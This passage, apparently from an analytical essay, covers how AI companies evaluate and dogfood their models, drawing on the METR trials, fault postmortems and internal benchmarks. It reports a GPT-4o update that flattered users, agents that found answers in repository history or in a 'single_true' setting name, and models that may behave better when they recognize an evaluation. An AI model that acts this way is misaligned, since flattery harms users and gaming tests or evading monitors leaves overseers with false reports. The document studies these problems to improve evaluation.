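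In both surveys, employees judged their employer's product. People with no stake in a tool may also misjudge how much time it saves, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed in a randomized trial published in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

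Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The result is no longer useful as a measurement of AI, since the models are long out of date and the developers knew their projects unusually well, but it is still relevant to dogfooding. These developers would surely have noticed if the AI had deleted a file, but they didn't notice that it was slowing them down. An employee's report that a tool broke is therefore much better evidence than a report that it makes them faster.

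METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. The trial was missing many of the tasks on which AI may have helped most, so METR decided to change its design.

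A lab that ran the same trial on its own staff would probably have a worse version of the same problem, since many employees now work with several agents at once. It would be easier to give everyone AI but randomly vary which model they get, without telling them. Employees would have less reason to withhold tasks, and their enthusiasm for a new release couldn't affect their opinion of it. The lab would still have to measure the results, because METR's trial suggests that asking people which model saved them more time wouldn't be enough.

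### When staff prefer a rival's product

Companies that make AI products differ in how freely they let staff use those of other companies. For security reasons, most Google employees couldn't use Claude Code or Codex in April 2026 unless they made a business case for an exception. Three former employees told Bloomberg that some Google DeepMind teams did use Claude Code, including people working on Gemini (*Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding*, Bloomberg, republished in The Star, 2026).

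In September, Google gave engineers across the company access to Claude Opus 5. According to Abdullahi's *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (2026), they use it through Antigravity, Google's own coding platform, and each has a quota. A Google spokesperson said that Gemini was still the main model and that outside models were for specialized work. IT之家's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026) reports that some employees had been frustrated because managers pressed them to become more efficient with AI while only certain teams could use Claude.

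Reuters reported in November 2025 that Amazon was steering engineers toward Kiro, its own coding tool, but in 2026 Amazon began to allow Claude and Codex. The Verge reported in January 2026 that Microsoft expected many engineers to use both Claude Code and its own GitHub Copilot and to say how they compared. Meta was spending billions of dollars a year on Claude by August 2026, according to a New York Times report that Liberty cites. A company can also lose access to a rival's models, as OpenAI did in 2025 when Anthropic cut it off.

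Google released Gemini 4 on September 30, 2026, with leading scores on several benchmarks. Bloomberg reported almost immediately that some employees who had used it were unimpressed, particularly with its coding. In 鲍's summary of the report, one person said the model was weak at front-end design, which determines how a website or app looks and responds. Two people thought Google had concentrated too much on benchmarks. Others believed Gemini 4 had caught up with the best models, and one employee described a broad consensus inside the company that it had. Some also thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were improving faster, according to The Star's *Google grapples with employee scepticism about new Gemini 4* (2026). Schoon's *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (2026) reports that Google called the claims about poor coding inaccurate and defended the model's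 performance.

In June, 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* had already described dozens of new memes a week on an internal message board. An employee said the number rose after product announcements and model updates, or when Jetski, an internal coding tool, broke down. The memes may therefore reflect some real faults, but few will contain the details an engineer needs to reproduce the fault.

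Such complaints deserve some weight because Google's employees benefit if Gemini succeeds, which makes criticism from them more surprising than praise. But employees who talk to reporters anonymously may be unhappier than their colleagues, and nobody outside Google knows how many others share their view.

Even a strong preference for Claude wouldn't show that Gemini is the worse model for most customers. Front-end design matters to a web developer but hardly at all to someone extracting information from videos, which is one of Gemini 4's strengths according to the same report. Engineers may also prefer a tool because it is available. A former employee told Bloomberg that people who tried Google's internal coding tools often couldn't get enough computing power. They might switch to Claude even if they thought Gemini's answers were just as good.

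Usage figures can also overstate how much employees like a model. Google makes AI use a factor in performance reviews, the former employee said, and it limits how much each engineer can use Claude. Heavy use of Gemini under those rules is weak evidence that engineers like it. Anthropic's retention test has the same weakness to the extent that employees feel obliged to use what their colleagues built.

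If engineers send all their front-end work to Claude, complaints about Gemini's front-end work will nearly stop even though Gemini hasn't changed. Banning Claude wouldn't solve this, because engineers could do the work by hand instead.

Because Claude is available inside Antigravity, Google may be able to see which tasks engineers choose to give Claude. The engineers have probably found Gemini weak at many of these tasks. Google could run a sample of them through both models and ask engineers to compare the results without knowing which model produced which. If the engineers still preferred Claude's web pages, the preference could not be explained by a shortage of computing power or by Claude's reputation.

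## Faults that passed both evaluation and internal use

Companies seldom publish enough about a bad release for outsiders to work out which checks it passed. OpenAI did in 2025, after an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. Anthropic did later that year, after server faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and again in 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. Their reports describe seven faults in all. Both companies wanted to present themselves well, but they had no reason to invent the admissions of error, which are the most useful parts of the reports.

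### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI said in a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, explains how that feedback influenced the model. OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

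People sometimes click thumbs up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update weakened the main signal that had limited flattery by combining the new signal from these ratings with other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks. Results from the offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts instead of live users, generally looked good, especially in those that tested behavior. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but hadn't yet made that work part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

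OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because the test counted thumbs up, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. The test also counted which of two answers people preferred and how they used ChatGPT, but flattery can improve those figures too.

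Before each launch, some of OpenAI's experts also spend a lot of time talking to the new model, which the company calls a "vibe check". They are judging the model rather than using it for their own work, so this isn't quite dogfooding. Some of them thought this version felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite a few people's vague misgivings. The company later called that the wrong decision.

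Ordinary use by staff might not have revealed the problem. OpenAI recognized afterward how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. An employee who asks a model to check a spreadsheet gives it little chance to encourage a rash decision, and one who is flattered may just be pleased and report nothing.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not working as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI found the problem in three days, faster than Anthropic found its own, probably because every user got the fault at once and OpenAI knew which update to suspect.

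### Three faults on Claude's servers

Three faults affected Claude at the same time in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to the servers that run Claude, not to the models. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and customers reach it directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

On August 5, Anthropic began accidentally sending some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers being prepared for conversations of up to a million tokens, which made the answers worse. At first, only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers greatly increased the number, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The problem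 was much rarer on the cloud companies' services, where the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

A conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there, so a few people got a string of bad answers while most saw nothing unusual. This made the complaints look contradictory. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4 and finished deploying the fix on its own service and Google's by September 16. It was still deploying the fix on Amazon's when it published the report.

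The corrupted output began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability, then choosing one partly at random. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so Claude might put a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests this affected, only that "a small subset" of English speakers might have seen foreign words. It reversed the change on September 2.

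The compiler fault also affected how Claude chose its next token on TPUs. Claude considers only the most probable tokens, so that it won't pick a nonsensical one. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so many chips each calculate some of the probabilities, then combine their results to find the highest-ranked tokens. Some steps in that calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they sometimes ranked different tokens first. When that happened, the most probable token could drop off the list. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

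In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code so that the steps would agree, then removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. The workaround had also been hiding an error in the TPU's compiler. To save time, Claude's servers used a shortcut that finds the highest-ranking tokens approximately, and the compiler error sometimes made it return completely wrong ones. This happened only with certain models and certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on.

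Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It reversed the change for Haiku on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also replaced the shortcut with an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic ordinarily checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also try the changes themselves and release them to a small group first. The misrouting would be hard to detect with a benchmark, because a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect about four questions in a test of 500. Even if Claude got all four wrong, the loss would be smaller than the variation from chance. The score of a model that answers 80% of questions correctly typically varies by about nine questions from one set of 500 to another. And a benchmark that doesn't go through the same routing as customers'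 requests can't detect the misrouting at all.

Another reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a stray Thai word appears halfway through a calculation, Claude may still reach the right answer. A benchmark that scores only the answer will then give it full marks, even though a customer who saw the word would know that something was broken.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, particularly those that customers haven't reported. This protects customers, but it kept engineers from searching through bad answers for a pattern.

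Customers began complaining in early August. At first Anthropic couldn't tell whether it was getting more complaints than usual, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, it didn't immediately connect the jump with that day's change to the servers, which seemed routine. The report doesn't mention whether Anthropic's own staff noticed anything. Some of them probably got a bad answer, but a person who gets one odd reply from a chatbot is more likely to ask again than to report it.

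### Less reasoning by default in Claude Code

In early March 2026, customers began complaining that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, attributes the decline to three changes to the harness. The models hadn't changed, and neither had the API, the service through which other companies' programs use Claude. A benchmark that called Claude directly through the API would therefore not have detected the decline.

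On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long Claude reasons, from high to medium. With high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside Claude Code.

Customers soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the reasoning setting easier to see so that users could turn it back up, but most left it on medium. On April 7, after nearly five weeks, Anthropic restored the higher default.

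Anthropic's tests had shown this decline, and Anthropic judged it acceptable in exchange for speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) therefore isn't quite right to conclude that evaluations and dogfooding caught none of the three problems. Anthropic may have misjudged the tradeoff because it was looking at an average. A slight overall decline could include a large one on the hardest tasks, and people who use Claude Code for hard tasks would have minded that much more than the wait.

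### Reasoning that disappeared after an idle hour

On March 26, Anthropic introduced the most complicated of the three problems while trying to save its customers money. Claude Code sends the whole conversation so far with each new message. Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of the earlier part, so they normally process only what is new. If the session sits idle for a while, they discard the copy and have to process everything again when the next message arrives, which counts against the customer's usage limit.

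The cost could be considerable for someone with a long conversation. In a Hacker News thread started by mfiguiere, Boris Cherny gave the extreme case of 900,000 tokens. The team first tried warning people and suggesting they clear old conversations. It then tried leaving out parts of a conversation after an idle hour, and found that leaving out Claude's old reasoning worked best.

Claude Code was supposed to discard the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it did so with every message for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent piece of reasoning. Claude could still see the files it had changed, but not why it had changed them. For example, if it had decided to leave a function alone because another program depended on it, it might rewrite that function a few messages later. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, Claude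 lost even the reasoning from that task.

The bug also worked against the purpose of the change. Discarding reasoning altered the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the servers had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

The change had passed reviews by several people and by automated tools, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and dogfooding. An automated test could miss the bug because such tests usually finish within minutes, and engineers don't want to wait an hour for one. To find it, an engineer would have had to write a test that simulated an hour passing and then continued for several more messages.

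Dogfooding should have done better, because engineers routinely leave sessions idle when they go to lunch, sit in meetings or leave their laptops on overnight. Such sessions are normal for some people, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open at once and estimated spending more time in sessions like these than in new ones.

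Anthropic's staff, however, weren't using quite the same system as its customers. Anthropic was running an internal-only server experiment with message queuing, which it says made the bug harder to reproduce, though it doesn't explain how. Similarly, a fix in AMD's internal software had kept its engineers from seeing an error that customers were getting.

Anthropic also tried the version that customers had and still didn't find the bug. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most sessions on the command line, the text window where programmers usually run Claude Code. An engineer who installed the public build, left it for an hour and came back would usually have seen it work properly, and could reasonably have concluded that the complaints had some other cause. The customers who ran into the bug were presumably in the remaining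 command-line sessions or using another affected product, such as Claude Cowork.

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. Afterward, it gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer to see whether a model could have found the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### The limit on words

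Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so before releasing it on April 16, Anthropic tried several ways to make it briefer. One was an instruction in Claude Code to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and none of the evaluations it ran showed a regression.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time to see its effect. On one evaluation, the word limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, four days after releasing it.

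Weeks of internal use didn't reveal this, which is unsurprising because detecting so small a decline takes thousands of scored tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were in the evaluation that found the drop, or how many other evaluations found none, so chance may have exaggerated the drop. But two models showed the same drop, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The repair may also have been incomplete. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who found that Claude Code still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal.

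### Why the investigation took seven weeks

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and published its explanation on April 23. The three problems affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a general decline that came and went. None of them was active from April 10 to April 16. At first, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems through internal use or evaluations.

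That may have made the complaints easier to discount. Nolan reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company denied that it had lacked transparency. If a tool works well for the people who make it, they may reasonably suspect that a customer is using it badly, so dogfooding can delay a diagnosis as well as speed one up.

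Some complaints contained details that could have narrowed the search. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had found Claude Code sloppy and repetitive for two weeks even with effort set to the maximum. The lower default effort couldn't have caused that, but the disappearing reasoning could have, since repetition was one of its symptoms.

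### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links Laurenzo to the account that filed it on Claude Code's GitHub page. The complaint included an analysis of logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which contained 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). Another developer, benvanik (2026), posted the same analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explained that Claude had written it from benvanik's own logs.

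The audit measured how Claude worked instead of judging what it produced. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing anything, so the audit counted how many files Claude read per edit. It also counted how often Claude edited a file it hadn't recently read and how often the user interrupted it.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to a file not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
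|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for the three causes Anthropic identified, but the dates fit less well. Most of the fall in reading came in February, before Anthropic had made any of the three changes. The logs end on April 1, so they cover only the first week of the disappearing reasoning and none of the period with the word limit. Interruptions roughly doubled again, to 11.4, between March 24 and April 1, possibly because of the disappearing reasoning.

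Something else must have contributed to the decline in February. One possibility is adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic made it the default on February 9. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied to the audit that this usually works better than a fixed amount of reasoning. But after reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied customer, Cherny reported that all five had used high effort and that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. Anthropic's April report doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause.

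The developer's work had also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and by early March was running five to ten or more across ten projects. Recorded requests to Claude rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The percentages in the audit imply that Claude made only about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the third, so a few unusual tasks could have raised the early figures. Claude read 21.8 files per edit in the first week and 6.3 in the next.

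The audit's explanation was that Anthropic had cut back Claude's reasoning and concealed the cut by no longer showing the reasoning to users. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. This may have been the display change that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed that.

The audit contained a good idea for finding such faults, though it probably got the cause wrong. Software can count reads per edit and interruptions from logs, without anyone filing a report or deciding whether an answer was correct. benvanik suggested that Anthropic track how often people, across all its customers, have to tell Claude to carry on when it stops too early. Such tracking would raise r in the detection formula.

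Other outside measurements are harder to use. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between models is almost no evidence for or against a fault in Claude Code. The head of another security firm, TrustedSec, said its team had tracked defects, security issues and how often Claude completed tasks, and had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan doesn't explain how the team combined these measures into one figure.

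### Why the checks missed them

The seven faults got through for four kinds of reason: staff were using a different build from customers, the fault appeared only under a rare condition, the tests were too insensitive to register it, or someone saw a sign of the problem and the company went ahead anyway (a "signal overruled" in the table). Most of the faults had more than one of these causes, so choosing the main one is partly a matter of judgment.

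| Fault | When customers had it | Main cause of the miss | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | April 24 to 29, 2025 | Signal overruled: expert testers felt something was off | Insensitive test: no evaluation measured sycophancy |
| Misrouted requests | August 5 to at least September 16, 2025 | Rare condition: 0.8% of requests at first | Insensitive test |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Insensitive test: Claude often recovered from errors | Rare condition |
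| Compiler fault | Late August to September 12, 2025 | Rare condition: certain models and batch sizes | Insensitive test |
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Signal overruled: tests had shown a small decline | None documented |
| Disappearing reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Different build: an internal experiment obscured the bug | Rare condition: an idle hour, in sessions where the display change didn't suppress the bug |
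| Word limit | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Insensitive test: only a wider set of evaluations showed the drop | None documented |

Of the seven faults, only the disappearing reasoning clearly involved a different build. Insensitive tests contributed to five. More tests of the same kind would probably not have helped with ChatGPT's flattery or Claude Code's lower effort, because the companies already had some evidence of a problem and gave more weight to something else.

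Internal use catches behavior that is both strange and frequent. When OpenAI's employees began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they "immediately noticed" that it kept mentioning goblins, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. A stray Thai word in Claude's output is just as strange, but an employee might have used Claude for weeks without seeing one.

### What the companies promised to change

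OpenAI promised to add evaluations of sycophancy to its launch process. These would probably have caught the flattering update, which ordinary users noticed within days, but they won't catch other undesirable traits that nobody has thought to measure.

OpenAI said it would let concerns about such traits block a launch even when the figures look good. This could have stopped the April update, but only if OpenAI had acted on testers' feeling that the model was slightly off. The company hasn't published how often testers feel that way about updates that turn out to be fine. If testers feel that way about half of those updates, always deferring to them would hold back many good ones. OpenAI could find out by asking testers to record their doubts before each launch, then checking which proved justified.

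OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. That might not have helped in April, since the people in the A/B test had liked the flattering version. Volunteers' feedback would be more useful if OpenAI asked them specific questions, such as whether the model had ever told them they were wrong.

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, partly to catch errors like the misrouting. Such tests might have detected the misrouting at its worst, when it affected 16% of requests, but would have needed to be very large to detect it at 0.8%. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters, which would have caught the Thai and Chinese words but not the syntax errors. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, which could have caught the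 compiler fault if run with the affected models and batch sizes. Finally, it planned better tools for investigating customers' feedback without compromising their privacy, which would speed up diagnosis but wouldn't prevent faults from reaching customers.

In 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. Such evaluations would very likely have caught the word limit, because they are how Anthropic eventually found the problem. Anthropic also added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads, so that a change meant for one model applies only to that model. This would have spared users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the word limit, which was a response to Opus 4.7's long answers.

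Anthropic promised longer trials, more evaluations and a gradual release for changes that might make Claude less intelligent. A gradual release might have shortened the period of lower default effort, because Anthropic could have compared complaints from users on medium and high effort before giving medium to everyone. It could also have exposed the bug that made reasoning disappear. That bug made the servers reprocess conversations, which raised customers' usage, and Anthropic can measure usage without reading the conversations. But Anthropic had intended the change that introduced the bug as an efficiency improvement, so its engineers might not have classed it as a risk to intelligence, in which case the new rule wouldn't have applied.

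Better automated code review is also meant to prevent faults like the disappearing reasoning. Opus 4.7's success is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew that the code it gave the model contained a serious bug. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the model raises on sound code. If there are many, engineers may learn to ignore its warnings.

The remedy most relevant to dogfooding is Anthropic's promise that more of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code. This probably wouldn't have revealed the word limit, whose effect was too small for anyone to notice. It might have made the lower default effort more obvious, though employees can change that setting. It would have been of limited help with the disappearing reasoning. The experiment that obscured that bug ran on Anthropic's servers, so if it covered employees' accounts, installing the public build might not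 have turned it off. Even without the experiment, the display change would have suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

Anthropic also promised only that "a larger share" of staff would use the public build. This limit is reasonable, because if all staff used that build, nobody would try new features before customers got them.

OpenAI had already gone further with its own coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation in October 2025, when customers were complaining that Codex had got worse but OpenAI's own use had shown no immediate sign of it. The company moved all its employees to the setup that customers had. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn new code on for some users and not others. Removing them addresses the weakness in Anthropic's plan, because two people with the same program can still get different behavior if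 their flags differ.

The team found several small faults, mainly by examining customers' reports and testing each type of hardware, but no single large one. For example, some older machines performed slightly worse, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. But the investigation missed at least one fault in the public build, according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* by johnzfitch, an outside developer. OpenAI had released the fault on October 1, before moving its employees to the customers' setup, and it was still there in January 2026, when johnzfitch reported the cause.

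## Tests and training data made from a company's own work

Once a company has fixed a fault or finished a piece of work, it can give the same problem to a new model and see how far the model gets. It can also train the model on the record of how its staff solved the problem. If the company uses the same work for both, it may test the model on answers the model has already seen.

### Turning a finished task into a test

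Suppose an engineer spent a day finding out why a payroll program skipped people who had changed departments, then edited three files to fix it. To turn this into a test, a colleague copies the code from just before the fix, writes a short description of the problem, and gives both to the model. The model can read the files, run programs and edit the code. When it finishes, a script runs the tests the engineer wrote for the original fix. The model passes if the program pays everyone and nothing else has broken.

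Hiding the answer can be hard because the software that stores past versions of the code may also contain later ones. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported this flaw in SWE-bench Verified, a public test made from 500 real problems in open-source projects. Some agents had looked through a project's history and could find the repair there.

Even the name of a setting can reveal part of a test's answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which a model had to decide which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model worked out that only one would, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name.

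The original tests can also be wrong. They may reject a good solution, for instance by requiring a function name that isn't in the description. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59% of them. Web Directions' *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a summary of an interview with two OpenAI employees, explains that the narrow tests had led models to guess details of the expected code. Tests may also accept a bad solution. If the payroll tests include only one person who changed departments, a program that adds that person by name will pass.

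Some work never had tests, so a person or another model has to grade the answer. If the original task was to explain why a training run went wrong, the grader compares the model's explanation with the cause that researchers eventually found.

Only finished work can become a test in this way. Unsolved bugs and abandoned projects are missing, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do what the staff couldn't.

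### OpenAI's internal tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, includes two tests based on the company's own work. OpenAI used both again a month later for GPT-5.2-Codex.

One evaluation was called OpenAI PRs, after pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. For each task, OpenAI restored its code to the state before an employee's change, told the model what was needed, and ran hidden tests on the result. The model had to pass all the tests.

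The other, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, used 20 past obstacles that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model received the code and the records of what had happened and had to diagnose the problem.

OpenAI has since dropped OpenAI-Proof Q&A because some of the problems couldn't be solved under test conditions. If five of the 20 were impossible, a perfect model would have scored 75%. Outsiders couldn't have discovered the flaw because they couldn't see the problems. OpenAI also dropped Monorepo-Bench, another test based on its internal code, because the scores were getting too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

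OpenAI replaced them with the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which it introduced with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It contains 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The evaluation also includes six tasks in which the model isn't told what to look for and has to rediscover misbehavior, or a badly designed training environment, that OpenAI found in its experiments.

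GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% in September 2026, which matches 32 of 41 bugs. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, so two models a few points apart may differ by only one or two bugs. Even if the 41 bugs were a random sample of all such bugs at OpenAI, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be from 63% to 88%.

That uncertainty matters because OpenAI uses these tests to help decide how dangerous a model is. Its rules set a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below the threshold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that model's system card, reports that OpenAI decided in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the threshold. Astra's debugging score,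 however, was below the level that OpenAI associates with the threshold.

In KernelGen 1P, another of OpenAI's tests, a model writes kernels, the small routines that do a chip's arithmetic, for OpenAI's own hardware. Each kernel must be correct and faster than an existing one, and the model mustn't cheat, for example by moving the calculation to an ordinary processor. Public examples of code for this hardware are presumably scarce, so the model can't rely much on memorized code. OpenAI says Astra performed strongly.

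Staff work can also test how a model behaves. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and used a monitor to flag serious misbehavior, such as breaking security rules. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of 54,000 tasks has a 95% chance of producing at least one instance of a behavior that occurs once in 18,000 tasks. In a test of 41 tasks, a model that misbehaves 1% of the time has a 66% chance of never misbehaving. However, the monitor can miss misbehavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that models may recognize when they are being evaluated. A model that does so may behave better in the simulation than it does at work.

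### Similar tests at Google and Anthropic

In January 2025, Pat Rondon and colleagues at Google described a benchmark made from 178 bugs in the company's issue tracker, 78 reported by people and 100 by automated tools. An agent using Gemini 1.5 Pro made 20 attempts at each bug. At least one attempt passed the tests for 73% of the bugs reported by tools and 25.6% of those reported by people. The researchers then read the passing repairs. They found at least one that did the same thing as the engineer's fix for 43% of the bugs reported by tools and 17.9% of those reported by people.

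The model is long out of date, but the difference between passing the tests and matching the fix is still a reason to be cautious about automatic scoring. Some repairs that passed without matching the fix may have been acceptable, so the true share of good repairs was probably between the two figures. Google's bugs also differed from those in SWE-bench in programming language and the number of files an engineer had to change, which suggests that results on public projects may not carry over to a company's own code.

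Anthropic has used a hiring exam as an internal test. Applicants for performance engineering jobs have to speed up a program for a simulated chip. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten every human applicant so far within the two-hour limit, using a method that makes several attempts and selects among them. The exam is a single problem that resembles the job but isn't a record of finished work. Anthropic later replaced the exam and published the original, so it can no longer serve as a secret test.

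| Test | Material | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research debugging | 41 bugs from its experiments | Share of bugs solved | GPT-6 Astra: 78.05% (September 2026) |
| OpenAI's Codex simulation | More than 54,000 internal tasks | Flags for serious misbehavior | GPT-6 Astra: about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol (September 2026) |
| Google's bug repair | 178 bugs from its issue tracker | Hidden tests, then reading by researchers | Gemini 1.5 Pro: matched the fix for 43% of tool-reported and 17.9% of human-reported bugs (January 2025) |
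| Anthropic's hiring exam | One optimization problem | Speed of the finished program | Claude Opus 4.5: above every applicant so far (November 2025) |

Tests like these are valuable because the tasks are real and the answers have never been on the web. A company also knows how long its staff took, so it can relate a model's score to hours of human work, which is harder to do with puzzles. But the tests contain one company's code, written in its preferred languages and habits, so a model that can debug OpenAI's experiments may be less useful to a hospital with 20-year-old billing software.

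There is also no outside check on the tasks or the scoring. OpenAI partly makes up for this by inviting others to run their own tests. For example, the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes METR's evaluation of AI self-improvement.

As models write more of a company's code, they also write more of the fixes that become tests for later models. If GPT-6 wrote a fix and the tests for it, a later GPT model may do well partly because it tends to solve problems the same way. A test built from work that people did without AI avoids this problem, but such work is getting scarce at AI companies.

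### How staff activity becomes training data

The same payroll repair could help train the next model. Suppose the engineer had asked an agent to do it, rejected its first attempt, corrected the second by hand, and added the result to the company's code. If the company kept a log of the session, it could use that log in several ways.

- The corrected version can serve as a demonstration, which the model learns to imitate.
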